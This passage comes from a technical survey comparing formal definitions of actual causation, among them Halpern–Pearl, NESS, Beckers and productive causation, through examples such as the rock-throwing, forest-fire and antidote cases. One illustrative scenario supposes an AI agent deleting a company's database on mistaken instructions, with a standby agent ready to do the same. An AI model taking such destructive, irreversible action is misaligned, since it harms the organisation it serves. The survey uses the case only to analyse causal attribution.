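Halpern and Pearl had rejected this restriction because of overdetermination, and the last three rows of the table show the result they wanted to avoid. In any model where Y = A ∨ B and both events occur, neither event is a cause by itself. The pair is a cause, because changing both events removes the outcome and changing only one doesn't. Halpern calls each event in such a set "part of a cause".

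He sees merit in both ways of classifying the match and the lightning. The original and updated definitions call each of them a cause of the fire in the dry forest, as many people would. But they also give that answer for the damp forest, where the fire needed both. The modified definition distinguishes the two cases by treating the match and the lightning as separate causes in the damp forest and as parts of a single cause in the dry one.

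Under the modified definition, a cause with two members means that both had to be different for the outcome not to happen. The pair is therefore the cause in the dry forest, where either member would have been enough alone. The label "joint cause" is easy to misread because in ordinary speech it suggests things that were enough only together, as in the damp forest.

The same test applies when two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and a bystander fails to step in front of the first bullet. One cause consists of both shots, and the other consists of the second shot and the bystander's inaction. The second shot is part of both causes, which a list of three separate causes would not show. But the bystander's inaction is still part of a cause, with the same standing as the first shot.

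Adding variables to a model can turn part of a cause into a cause. Halpern adds three variables to the dry forest model to represent whether the fire was started by lightning only, by the match only, or by both. The forest burns if any of them is 1. In fact both started it, so "lightning only" and "match only" are 0. If we hold those two at 0 and remove the lightning, "both" also becomes 0 and the forest doesn't burn. The lightning is now a cause by itself, and so is the match. Halpern defends this result as desirable, on the grounds that anyone who includes such variables cares how the fire started. But it means that the match can be a cause in one correct model of the fire and only part of a cause in another.

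### How the three definitions are related

Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is by itself a cause under both the original and the updated definitions. Suppose the events X₁, …, Xₙ together are a cause under the modified definition, with some variables W frozen. To show that X₁ alone is a cause under the original definition, we use a contingency that keeps W frozen and changes X₂, …, Xₙ. If we change X₁ too, the outcome disappears, so AC2(a) holds. If we leave X₁ as it was, the outcome must still occur. Otherwise X₂, …, Xₙ would pass the modified test without X₁, and the full set would not be minimal.

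The guard clauses hold for the same reason. If the outcome disappeared when we returned some variables to their actual values, or when we applied only part of the contingency, we could freeze those variables and again find a smaller set that passes. In the dry forest, this recipe turns the pair into the contingency that the original definition used for the lightning, setting the match to 0.

The converse fails. Halpern gives an example from the philosopher Brad Weslake, in which a lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position. The actual settings are A = 1, B = −1 and C = −1, so the lamp is on because B and C match. Intuitively, the position of A had nothing to do with the lamp being on.

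The original and updated definitions nevertheless count A = 1 as a cause. Suppose we move B to 1 and leave C at −1. With A at 1, A and B match and the lamp is on. With A at 0, all three differ and the lamp is off. The updated guard doesn't rule this contingency out, because with A at 1 the lamp is on whether or not we move B. The modified definition does, because B wasn't actually at 1. Moving either B or C to 0 turns the lamp off, so each is a but-for cause. The lamp can't go off unless one of them moves, so A isn't part of any minimal set.

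The table lists all the tests so far in order: a single event that passes one test also passes every test below it.

| Test | Event that passes this test but not the one above |
|---|---|
| But-for cause | |
| Cause (modified) | Suzy's throw |
| Part of a cause (modified) | The match in the dry forest |
| Cause (updated) | Switch A at 1 |
| Cause (original) | Loading the gun that nobody fired |

The same thing happens in less artificial examples than the lamp, such as elections. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under all three definitions, the two votes for B did not help A to win. Now add a third candidate, C, for whom nobody votes. Under the original and updated definitions, each vote for B becomes a cause of A's victory. The contingency moves eight of A's voters to C, which leaves A with nine votes, B with two and C with eight. A still wins if both of B's voters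 stay with B, but if one of them moves to C, A and C tie at nine. The modified definition doesn't allow the eight voters to move, so the votes for B are neither causes nor parts of causes.

Halpern's last example is harder to judge. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The verdicts depend on how much it takes to kill them:

| Lethal amount | Original and updated | Modified |
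|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B | A and B |
| 80 kg | A, and perhaps B | A only |
| 50 kg | A and B | The pair, with A and B as parts |

In the middle row, the first two definitions make B a cause only if A could have dumped an amount between 0 and 100 kilograms, such as 50. It seems wrong for whether B is a cause to depend on amounts that A never dumped. Under the modified definition, B is not a cause whatever amounts A could have dumped, but Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause. He suggests handling such cases with a separate measure of blame that takes into account what B knew about how much others were dumping.

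### Freezing along one route

Hitchcock held variables at their actual values before Halpern did. His *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001) describes a trainee assassin who shoots his victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The structure is the same as in the polite Billy example, so Lewis's chains make the trainee's shot a cause only if we imagine his bullet vanishing in mid-air. Hitchcock finds it suspicious that we readily see causation through such an obscure chain but not through obvious ones. When a hiker survives by ducking to avoid a boulder, for example, nobody thinks the boulder caused him to survive. For the trainee, Hitchcock instead holds fixed the fact that the supervisor did not shoot. If the trainee had not shot either, the victim would have lived.

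As Halpern states it, the test is to pick one causal route from the candidate to the outcome, hold every variable off that route at its actual value, and apply the but-for test. Any event that passes is also a cause under the modified definition, because we can let W be the set of variables off the route.

Hitchcock's test and the modified definition can disagree when an event acts by two routes at once. In Halpern's example, B = A, C = A and D = B ∨ C, with every variable equal to 1. We can think of A as a match that lights two fuses, B and C, either of which would set off the charge. Without the match there is no explosion, so the match is a but-for cause. But Hitchcock's test has us follow one fuse while freezing the other as lit, so the charge goes off even without the match. The same happens whichever fuse we follow, so the test doesn't count the match as a cause. The modified definition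 does, because it doesn't require us to freeze either fuse. Hitchcock also has a version that lets variables off the route take some values other than their actual ones. Halpern accepts that this version solves the case but objects that it is closer to the original definition and has problems of its own.

Some unwanted causes pass both tests. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we keep the poison and remove the antidote, he dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival. But without the antidote there would have been no poison, and he would have survived anyway. Halpern concedes that none of the three Halpern–Pearl definitions handles this case, and he relies on a further theory of which situations are normal enough to consider.

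Halpern also discusses what Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, calls the H-account. It too follows a route, but variables off the route may take non-actual values, as long as every variable on the route keeps its actual value. This makes the match a full cause in the dry forest. With the lightning set to 0, the match is still dropped and the forest still burns, but without the match there would be no fire.

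The vote-counting machine is a counterexample to the H-account as well as to Pearl's causal beams. To test whether the first of the two votes is a cause, we have to set the second to 0. That changes the count from 2 to 1, which is not allowed under the H-account because the count lies on the route from the first vote to the outcome. The same is true with the votes swapped, so neither is a cause. Under the modified definition, the pair of votes is a cause and each vote is part of it, with or without the machine.

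Hall himself had a different complaint, that structural-equation accounts don't distinguish a system's default state from deviations from it, and he proposed a new theory to replace them. In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hitchcock (2009) answered the criticism and gave counterexamples to Hall's theory.

### But-for causes, given a fact

A simpler way to put the modified definition is that A is a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B given some fact C. Suzy's throw is a but-for cause of the shattering given that Billy's rock did not hit. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, turn this into a general definition:

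1. A and B are both true.
2. There is a true statement C such that, if A were false and C still true, B would be false.
3. A is minimal, so that nothing weaker than A would do in its place.

Because the definition is stated without equations or interventions, it applies to any model that determines what would have happened if something else had been true, including the models of nearby possible worlds that Lewis and Robert Stalnaker used for counterfactuals.

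Halpern and Pass also give a reason for freezing variables besides getting the right answer about Suzy. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a loan decision in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks people of that gender are. To find the effect through salary alone, we can hold the perceived reliability at its actual value and change the gender. The phrase "given C" specifies which features of the case we hold fixed.

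In a structural model a cause has to be a list of variables with values, but in the new version A and B can also be either-or statements, beliefs, or statements about what would have happened. For instance, one can ask whether someone's belief that a vaccine worked caused her to take it. Unlike interventions, the new version also allows backtracking, which means reasoning from an event to its earlier causes. If Billy would have stayed away only on a day when Suzy stayed away too, his throw counts as a cause of the shattering. Adding the actual context to C rules out such reasoning.

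For ordinary structural models, the advantage of Halpern and Pass's definition is clarity. They prove that it gives the same causes as the modified definition if C can only be a list of variables with their actual values. With other choices of C, the verdicts can change. For example, "Suzy's rock did not hit or Billy's did not" is true in the bottle story and remains true if neither rock hits. If C may take this form, then Billy's throw is a cause on Halpern and Pass's reading of such statements in structural models. If C may be any "or" statement, everything becomes a cause of everything that happened. Users of the definition therefore have to decide again what to hold fixed, a decision that the 2015 clause had largely removed.

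They also point out that the modified definition limits the values of the frozen variables but lets the candidate cause take any other value. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. He runs away, and it explodes. He could have entered the right code, so his running away is a cause of the explosion under the modified definition. Under the new definition, if C can't contain "or" statements, the result depends on what he would actually have entered if he had stayed, so his running away is not a cause if he didn't know the code. The new definition seems better for 100 digits, but the modified definition seems better for a one-digit code, where he could have tried all ten possibilities.

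### Reading the result

The definition is simpler than its predecessors, but critics can object that it shifts the difficulty to interpreting its results. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther consider two rocks that hit a window at the same instant, each hard enough to break it, and say that each throw is arguably a cause. Under the modified definition, the cause is the two throws together. To match the ordinary judgement, we have to add a rule that parts of causes count as causes. Halpern encourages this because he thinks that what we call causes in everyday language often correspond to parts of causes in his definition.

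The rule removes much of the modification's advantage. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* applies it to the examples throughout Halpern's paper and finds only three where the modified and updated definitions still give different results: the lamp, the election with a third candidate, and the river.

In one example, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the man survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused his survival. The first two definitions count it as a cause, but the modified definition does not, which is one of Halpern's main successes. However, the modified definition does count the antidote and the assassin's restraint together as a cause, so the antidote is part of one. The example has the same structure as the dry forest, because the man survives if the assassin refrains or the bodyguard acts, and both happened.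 Counting parts of causes as causes therefore gives the right answer for the match thataused the forest fire but the wrong one for the antidote, and not counting them does the reverse. Halpern thinks it is not so unreasonable to call the antidote part of a cause, and suggests that anyone who disagrees can appeal to considerations of normality.

Counting parts of causes as causes sometimes brings in events that worked against the outcome. In another of Halpern's examples, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all agree against the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so the group goes on the round-up. Under the modified definition, only the first vote is a cause on its own, though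 Halpern's intuition is that the second was one too. Counting parts does include the second vote, because changing it together with the third gives the campfire a majority, while changing either alone has no effect. But it also includes the third vote, and likewise the fourth and fifth, although all three were votes against the round-up.

The definition can also produce a long list of causes. In the 17–2 election, A loses if eight of A's voters switch to B, so any eight of the seventeen are a cause. (Halpern's paper gives the number as ten, but eight switches already make the result 9–10.) There are 24,310 such causes, though "any eight of A's voters" describes them all.

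Much of the difficulty goes away if we keep the whole result, including the witness. If nothing was frozen, as with the match and the lightning, changing everything in the cause would have prevented the outcome. If something was frozen, as with Suzy's throw, the change might not have prevented it, because freezing a variable can hide a backup. An engineer deciding what to repair needs to know which case applies, and a list of events marked "cause" doesn't include that information.

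Halpern and Pass don't require an explanation to contain a whole cause. It must be enough for the outcome in every situation that the person asking considers possible, and when it is true, at least one of its facts must be part of a cause. For example, "Suzy threw" can explain the broken bottle even if the two rocks arrived together, so that only the two throws together caused it to break.

The objection is strongest when someone needs a yes-or-no answer about one event. For a court trying the arsonist, "part of a cause" leaves liability as undecided as Pearl's "contributory cause" did. Halpern acknowledges that his modified definition partly revives Pearl's distinction.

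## Definitions based on sufficient sets and on production

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") in the 1980s from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. In the dry forest, the arsonist's match was enough by itself, so it is a full cause of the fire, and we don't have to suppose that the lightning never struck. The lightning is a cause for the same reason. In the damp forest, neither was enough alone, but each is a necessary element of the set containing both, so both are causes.

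Pearl found the idea appealing but thought the language of logical necessity and sufficiency inadequate for stating it. Wright, for his part, is sceptical of accounts built on structural equations. According to Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, the two men agree more than this suggests. Wright wants sufficiency to rest on causal laws, which run from conditions to consequences and not back, and a structural equation expresses just such a law. The test then takes the following form. In a given context, X = x is a direct NESS cause of Y = y if there is a set W of other variables (possibly empty), with actual values w\*, such that:

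1. X = x actually holds;
2. X = x and W = w\* together guarantee Y = y through Y's own equation, whatever values the other variables take; and
3. W = w\* alone does not guarantee Y = y.

X = x is a NESS cause of Y = y if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other.

In the bottle story, Suzy's throw guarantees that her rock hits, and the hit guarantees that the bottle shatters. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because it could affect the bottle only if his rock hit. His rock didn't hit, and his throw did nothing to guarantee that it wouldn't. Loading the gun that nobody fired isn't a cause either, because the loading helps guarantee a death only together with a shot from that gun. We get these verdicts without searching for a contingency, since every member of a sufficient set has to be a fact.

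The chains are a problem here, as they were for Lewis. A falling boulder guarantees that the hiker ducks, and his ducking guarantees that he survives, so the boulder is a NESS cause of his survival. Or suppose that Suzy stays home and Billy breaks the bottle. Her not throwing guarantees that her rock doesn't hit, which together with Billy's throw guarantees that his rock does, so her not throwing is a NESS cause of the shattering. Beckers finds this result unacceptable. Later definitions keep the sufficient set and add some requirement that the cause make a difference.

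### Twelve definitions from one idea

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers worked through the ways of making "necessary element of a sufficient set" precise. A set of facts can be sufficient for an outcome in three senses:

- Direct sufficiency: the set guarantees the outcome whatever values we give to all the other variables.
- Strong sufficiency: the set guarantees the outcome through a network of intermediate variables, whose values it also guarantees, whatever happens outside the network.
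- Weak sufficiency: the outcome follows if we set the variables in the set and leave everything else to its own equation.

We can require each of the three kinds of sufficiency to hold in every context or only in the actual one, which gives six notions of sufficiency. "Necessary" can mean that the set stops being sufficient when we remove the candidate cause from it, or that it stops being sufficient when we change the candidate to some other value. Combining the six notions with these two readings gives twelve definitions of actual causation. One of them is impossible to satisfy and several are equivalent, which leaves six distinct definitions.

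One of the six is the modified definition, which results from combining weak sufficiency in the actual context with the second reading of "necessary". Sufficiency then holds automatically, because the set contains only actual values, and the necessity requirement is Halpern's clause. The original and updated definitions are not equivalent to any of the twelve. Halpern had defended his revision mainly by the results it gives on examples, and Beckers thinks this derivation is arguably a better reason to prefer the modified definition.

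Four of the other five definitions fail on examples. The one based on direct sufficiency allows only variables in the outcome's own equation to be causes, which excludes Suzy's throw. Another rejects some but-for causes, a third counts Billy's throw as a cause, and a fourth counts any event that is strongly sufficient for the outcome, even if its alternative would also have been strongly sufficient. Beckers recommends the remaining definition, under which X = x is a cause if, together with some other facts, it is strongly sufficient for the outcome along some network, and another value x′ in its place would not be sufficient along that network or any part of it.

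As Halpern wanted, the recommended definition counts the first two votes in the vote on the ranch as causes, but not the three opposing votes. It is also less sensitive than the modified definition to whether one event depends on another. In the equation for the prisoner's death, D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, it counts the loading of the second man's gun as a cause exactly when the second man fires. The modified definition makes the loading part of a cause if the second and third men fire independently. But if the second man fires because the third does, so that B = C, the modified definition no longer makes the loading part of any cause.

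A counterexample by Rosenberg and Glymour shows why that might matter. A gang leader orders a follower to join him in a murder, and both shoot the victim at once, each shot being enough to kill. Let L be 1 if the leader gives the order and shoots, F if the follower shoots and V if the victim dies:

- F = L
- V = L ∨ F

The leader passes the but-for test, because without him neither man shoots. The follower fails the modified definition. If he doesn't shoot and we hold L at 1, the victim still dies, and the pair of events is not minimal because changing L alone prevents the death. So the follower is not even part of a cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable". All the other definitions in Beckers's comparison count both men as causes. The modified definition's verdict is odd even without the moral objection, because if the leader only gave the order and two followers did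 the shooting, it would make each follower's shot part of a cause.

### Asking what the alternative would have done

In 2017 Beckers and Joost Vennekens proposed a definition that amounts to NESS with one further requirement, though they didn't know of the connection at the time. X = x must be a NESS cause of the outcome, and for some other value x′, X = x′ must not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome had it occurred instead. The boulder no longer counts as a cause of the hiker's survival, because its absence would also have guaranteed survival. The match still counts as a cause of the fire, because its absence would not have contributed to the fire.

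But Suzy's throw fails, because not throwing would also have been a NESS cause of the shattering. If she hadn't thrown, her rock would not have hit, and that, together with Billy's throw, would have guaranteed that his rock hit and the bottle shattered. The trainee assassin's shot fails in the same way, because if he hadn't shot, the supervisor would have. Beckers and Vennekens defended the verdict on the trainee by appealing to probability, and in 2018 they published a version that uses the timing of events to deal with cases like Suzy's.

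Beckers later found a remedy that needs neither. His counterfactual NESS definition compares the two values along a particular route. X = x is a cause if:

1. it is a NESS cause of the outcome along some path of intermediate variables; and
2. for some other value x′, X = x′ would not have been a NESS cause of the outcome along that path or along any path that uses only variables from it.

Suzy's throw shatters the bottle through her rock hitting it. Without her throw, the bottle would have shattered through Billy's rock hitting it, which is not on that path, so her throw is a cause. The trainee's shot is also a cause, because it kills the victim directly, whereas holding his fire would have led to the victim's death through the supervisor. The boulder is still not a cause of survival, because survival would also have been guaranteed directly without a boulder, with no variable outside the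 original path involved.

A more recent definition, from Beckers (2025), *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reaches similar verdicts by allowing an equation to give a set of possible values instead of a single one. Beckers argues that what depends on Suzy's throw when we ignore Billy matters even though Billy was there, because we are rarely certain of our model, and simpler models with fewer arrows remain possible, though less plausible. An event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in a suitably simplified model. To simplify the bottle story, we replace the arrow from Billy's hit to the shattering with indeterminacy. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits, and otherwise may or may not shatter. Without her throw it might have survived, so her throw is a cause.

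### The switch and the router

Comparing routes has a price, which shows up when an event does nothing except choose between them. Suppose that a switch S sends current through one of two circuits, and a light Y comes on if either circuit is active:

- C₁ = S
- C₂ = ¬S
- Y = C₁ ∨ C₂

The switch is at 1, so C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0 and Y = 1. Most people say the switch's position did not cause the light to come on, since the light would have come on either way. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), a technical report from Columbia University, uses this example against nearly all earlier definitions.

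| Test | What happens | Is S = 1 a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | With S = 0, C₂ = 1 and the light is on | no |
| Modified definition | With S = 0 and C₂ held at 0, the light is off | yes |
| NESS | S = 1 guarantees C₁ = 1, which guarantees Y = 1 | yes |
| Beckers–Vennekens (2017) | S = 0 would have guaranteed Y = 1 through C₂ | no |
| Counterfactual NESS | S = 0 would not have guaranteed Y = 1 through C₁ | yes |
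| Nondeterministic | Without the arrow from C₂ to Y, the light might be off if S = 0 | yes |

The definition that Beckers recommends in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* also counts this switch as a cause, although he used an example with a switch to argue for the definition. In that example, taken from Halpern and Pearl, an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. The model has one variable for the track, so both positions of the switch act through the same variable, and the switch is not a cause. If each track has its own variable, the equations are the same as in the light example, so the switch counts as a cause.

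Routing in AI systems often has this structure. Suppose a company runs two copies of a language model with a fault that makes it answer a certain question wrongly. A router sends the question to the first copy, and the user gets the wrong answer. S is now the router's choice, C₁ and C₂ indicate which copy returned the wrong answer, and Y indicates whether the user received it.

One reason to call the routing a cause is that it was part of the process that delivered the wrong answer. The first copy gave that answer and ran only because the router chose it, while the second copy never received the question. Another reason is consistency with the story of the polite Billy, which has exactly the same equations as the switch, with the flight of Suzy's rock as C₁ and Billy's throw as C₂. Anyone who relies only on the equations and thinks Suzy broke the bottle must also call the routing a cause.

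However, the routing made no difference to whether the user got a wrong answer, and changing it would not prevent the next one. The wrong answer depended on the fault in the shared model. If we add the fault as a variable E, so that C₁ = S ∧ E and C₂ = ¬S ∧ E, then E passes the but-for test and the routing still fails it. A definition that counts the routing as a cause would also have to count every load balancer and scheduler that chose among identical machines along the way, and an engineer would have to rule them all out before finding anything to repair.

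For repair, the second argument is stronger, because an incident log can record which copy answered without calling the choice of copy a cause. The dispute doesn't arise if the router could also have sent the question to a sound model, because its choice is then a but-for cause of the wrong answer. The choice is also a but-for cause if the outcome under investigation is that the first copy gave a wrong answer, which might matter if the copies keep separate logs or serve different customers. But the argument from consistency remains, since anyone who denies that the routing is a cause has to explain how Suzy's case is different.

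### Productive actual causation

The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2004 that we use "cause" for two relations. An outcome depends on an event if it would have been different without it, while an event produces an outcome if its influence travels to the outcome through the steps in between. Lee and Bareinboim require both. To test whether X = x caused Y = y, we choose another value x′ for X and a witness, which is a set W of other variables with values of our choosing. These need not be the actual values, but only variables that would keep their actual values when X changes to x′ may go into W. X = x is a cause if some choice meets three conditions:

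1. Dependence. Changing X to x′ and setting W changes Y. No smaller part of X and W can change Y without the rest, even if we choose other values for the variables in W.
2. Production. There is a path of arrows from X to Y on which every variable in between lies outside W, changes its value under the intervention, and is itself a cause of Y = y.
3. Asymmetry. In the model where X is set to x′, X = x′ does not meet the first two conditions for Y = y.

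A path that consists of a single arrow from X to Y meets the production condition automatically.

The restriction on W distinguishes the switch example from the dry forest. The lightning strikes whether or not the arsonist drops the match, so we may set the lightning to 0, and the fire then depends on the match. But changing the switch changes both circuits, so we may not set either of them. W must therefore be empty, and since the light comes on whichever way the switch is set, the switch fails the first condition. The first circuit being active is a cause of the light, because with C₂ = 0 the light goes off if we set C₁ to 0. Similarly, in the router example, the first copy's wrong answer is a cause of what the user received, but the routing is not.

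Suzy's throw meets all three conditions. If she doesn't throw, both hits change, so the only variable we may set is Billy's throw. Setting it to 0 as well leaves the bottle intact, and neither change would do this alone, so dependence holds. The path runs through her rock's hitting, which changes from 1 to 0 and is itself a cause by the same witness, so production holds. Asymmetry holds because, if she hadn't thrown, her not throwing would not meet the first two conditions, since changing it to a throw always shatters the bottle. Billy's throw fails the production condition. We can make the shattering depend on it by keeping Suzy's rock from hitting, but the only path runs through his rock's hitting, which is actually 0 and stays 0 without his throw.

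The restriction also handles a case that Halpern conceded none of the Halpern–Pearl definitions gets right. An assassin poisons a man's coffee only because a bodyguard has put in an antidote. If we remove the antidote, the assassin adds no poison, so we may not hold the poison fixed. The man therefore survives without the antidote, and the antidote is not a cause of his survival.

Lee and Bareinboim summarize the comparison in a table of three standard cases:

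| Definition | Switch | Preemption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, updated and modified | wrong | right | right |
| Beckers–Vennekens | right | wrong | right |
| Counterfactual NESS | wrong | right | right |
| Nondeterministic | wrong | right | right |
| Productive | right | right | right |

The modified definition gets its mark for overdetermination only because the match and the lightning together count as a joint cause under it. The row for Beckers and Vennekens is dated 2018 but gives results for the simple definition, without the timing they added that year.

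Based on this table, Lee and Bareinboim claim that their definition is, to their knowledge, the first for structural causal models to classify correctly all the canonical cases that separate earlier ones. Their assessment depends on which cases are canonical and what the right answers are. The preemption column covers the bottle story in which both children throw. In the story of the polite Billy, their definition does not count Suzy's throw as a cause of the shattering, and it could not do so while also excluding the switch. They acknowledge this and offer two ways to restore the usual verdict. One is to make the outcome specify whose rock broke the bottle. The other borrows a legal doctrine on which a voluntary act breaks the chain of causes. If the modeller declares Billy's decision voluntary, we cut the arrows into it and hold it at its actual value, and Suzy's throw becomes a cause.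 Both remedies rely on information that the original equations don't contain.

If the assassin refrains from poisoning the coffee and the bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, the definition counts the antidote as a cause of the man's survival, and many people would disagree. Lee and Bareinboim leave this case to a separate theory of what is normal.

The second is one of their own examples. A controller is on, and a relay that inverts its signal is therefore off. A device that needs the controller off and the relay on stays off. They say that intuitively the relay's being off doesn't cause the device to stay off, and they count it in their favour that their definition gives this result, because changing the controller alone is enough to start the device. But this example has the same structure as the murder by the gang. The controller's being on corresponds to the leader's shooting, the relay's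 being off to the follower's shooting, and the device's staying off to the victim's death. So under their definition the follower's shooting isn't a cause of the death either, which is the verdict that Rosenberg and Glymour thought intolerable.

The production condition also seems to be worded more strictly than intended. The formal statement requires each variable on the path to be a cause by the same witness as X. Lee and Bareinboim illustrate the definition with a captain who orders two riflemen to fire, either of whom would kill the prisoner. The witness for the captain's order has to be empty, since both shots change with the order, but the first rifleman's shot qualifies as a cause only if we set the second's to 0. Read literally, the definition would not count the order as a cause of the death, although the order is a but-for cause. Their worked solution and their algorithm let each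 variable on the path have its own witness, so this is presumably what they mean.

### The standby case

The definition rejects the switch by refusing to let us hold a backup still if the backup responds to the candidate. In other cases this excuses the event that did the damage. Suppose that an AI agent deletes a company's database. A standby agent, working from the same mistaken instructions, would have deleted it if the first one hadn't. Let X be 1 if the first agent deletes the database, Y if the standby does and D if the database is gone:

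- X = 1
- Y = ¬X
- D = X ∨ Y

The actual values are X = 1, Y = 0 and D = 1. If we change X to 0, the standby acts, so Y changes and we are not allowed to hold it at 0. Then D = 0 ∨ 1 = 1, so the dependence condition fails and the first agent's deletion is not a cause of the loss. The standby's inaction is not a cause either, because the database would still be deleted if the standby had acted too. The definition therefore finds no cause of the loss in this model.

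Lee and Bareinboim present these same equations as a "reduced switch", in which a switch controls a light directly and also controls a relay that opposes it. The verdict sounds right in that case but wrong when X is an act of destruction, because an unused standby then keeps the only deletion that took place from counting as a cause.

Now suppose that somebody asks whether the standby was running that day. It was, so we add a variable G for its readiness, with G = 1, and change one equation:

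- Y = G ∧ ¬X

Everything that happened is the same as before, and so is everything that would have happened if the first agent had not acted. But G does not respond to X, so we may now put it into W. We test X = 1 with x′ = 0 and G set to 0:

1. Dependence. Y = 0 ∧ 1 = 0 and D = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so the database survives. Changing X alone leaves G = 1 and the standby deletes the database. Setting G to 0 alone leaves the first agent's deletion in place. Both changes are necessary, and the condition holds.
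2. Production. An arrow runs directly from X to D, so there is nothing between them to check.
3. Asymmetry. In the model where X is set to 0, the standby deletes the database. For X = 0 to pass the dependence condition there, changing X to 1 would have to be able to save the database. It can't, because D = 1 ∨ Y = 1 whatever else we set. So X = 0 fails, and the condition holds.

The first agent's deletion is now a cause, but the standby's readiness is not. The only path from the standby's readiness to the loss goes through the standby's action, which stays at 0 when we change G.

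Adding one more variable reverses the verdict again. Let R be 1 if the first agent has permission to delete the database, which it does, and let X now stand for its attempt, so that D = (X ∧ R) ∨ Y. The first two conditions hold as before. In the model where X is set to 0 and the standby deletes the database, we can change X to 1 and set R to 0. The standby then stays out, the first agent's attempt fails, and the database survives. Neither change alone would save it. X = 0 therefore also passes the first two conditions, so asymmetry fails and X = 1 is not a cause.

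| Model | Variables we may set when X changes | Is X = 1 a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Y = ¬X, D = X ∨ Y | none | no |
| Y = G ∧ ¬X, D = X ∨ Y | G | yes |
| Y = G ∧ ¬X, D = (X ∧ R) ∨ Y | G and R | no |

Lee and Bareinboim give an example with the structure of the last row, a device that passes on one of two inputs according to a control signal. They regard the negative verdict as correct, and for a pure selector it is. But the deletion remains a cause in another realistic version of the standby, which acts whenever the database is still there and not only when the first agent makes no attempt. The equations then match those of the bottle, and X = 1 is a cause even with both G and R in the model.

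Lee and Bareinboim say that intermediate variables tracing how the outcome came about separate preemption from switching. The standby case suggests that these variables are not enough. In the bottle story, the test of Suzy's throw works because we may set Billy's throw to 0. If we take his throw for granted and write BH = ¬SH, the model still includes her rock's hitting, but it has no variable left that we may set, and her throw is no longer a cause. The definition needs a variable that could have disabled the backup without affecting the candidate cause.

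An investigator could routinely include the readiness of every backup, but would still have to notice when a further variable turns the case into a switch. The modified definition and counterfactual NESS are less sensitive to the choice of variables here. Both count the first agent's deletion as a cause in all three models, and they also count the router as a cause.

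## How the choice of variables and of normal behaviour changes the verdict

When we added variables to an accurate model of the deleted database, the productive definition's verdict changed and the modified definition's verdict did not. But the modified definition also applies only to a model of a case, and an event can be a cause in one model and not in another. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) illustrates this with a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer might blame the road's design, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. All four answers are reasonable, and each fits a model with different variables.

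Once somebody has chosen a model's variables, whether its equations are correct is a matter of fact, because they describe what would happen under interventions, which people can in principle check. But the choice of variables is partly a matter of judgement, and so is any verdict that depends on it.

### The bottle in two models

The coarse model of the bottle story contains only the two throws and the shattering, with BS = ST ∨ BT. The fine model adds SH and BH, which record whose rock hit.

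| Definition | Throws that are causes in the coarse model | Throws that are causes in the fine model |
|---|---|---|
| Original and updated | each throw | Suzy's |
| Modified | the two together | Suzy's |
| NESS | each throw | Suzy's |
| Productive | each throw | Suzy's |

No definition could give the two throws different verdicts in the coarse model, because exchanging the names ST and BT leaves the equation and the actual values the same. The coarse model also correctly models another story, in which both rocks hit at the same instant and there is no more reason to call one throw a cause than the other.

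Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that, in general, a model of a preemption case needs a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. Lawyers look for evidence that distinguishes the candidates in this way. To show that A's shot killed the victim and B's didn't, a prosecutor might present evidence that the bullet entered from the left, whereas B's would have entered from the right.

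### An antidote with nothing to counter

Missing variables can also give credit to an event that did nothing. An example is the antidote that a bodyguard puts in a man's coffee although the assassin has decided not to poison it. Let P be 1 if there is poison, A if there is antidote and S if the man survives:

- P = 0
- A = 1
- S = ¬P ∨ A

This equation has the same form as the one for the dry forest, so the antidote is a cause under the original and updated definitions and part of a cause under the modified definition.

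Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, suggests adding a variable N for the chemical reaction in which the antidote neutralises the poison:

- N = P ∧ A
- S = ¬P ∨ N

There was no poison, so N = 0. We can run the modified test in both models:

| Model | Change | Frozen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without N | A ← 0 | any choice | S = 1 |
| Without N | P ← 1 | any choice | S = 1 |
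| Without N | P ← 1 and A ← 0 | nothing | S = 0 |
| With N | A ← 0 | any choice | S = 1 |
| With N | P ← 1 | N = 0 | S = 0 |

In the second model, the absence of poison is a cause by itself. The man can die only if there is poison, so any set of changes that kills him must include P, and P alone is enough. The antidote therefore belongs to no minimal set and does not count as a cause. The original and updated definitions give the same verdict because the antidote could have saved the man only by neutralising poison, and it neutralised none. Billy's throw is not a cause under them for the same reason.

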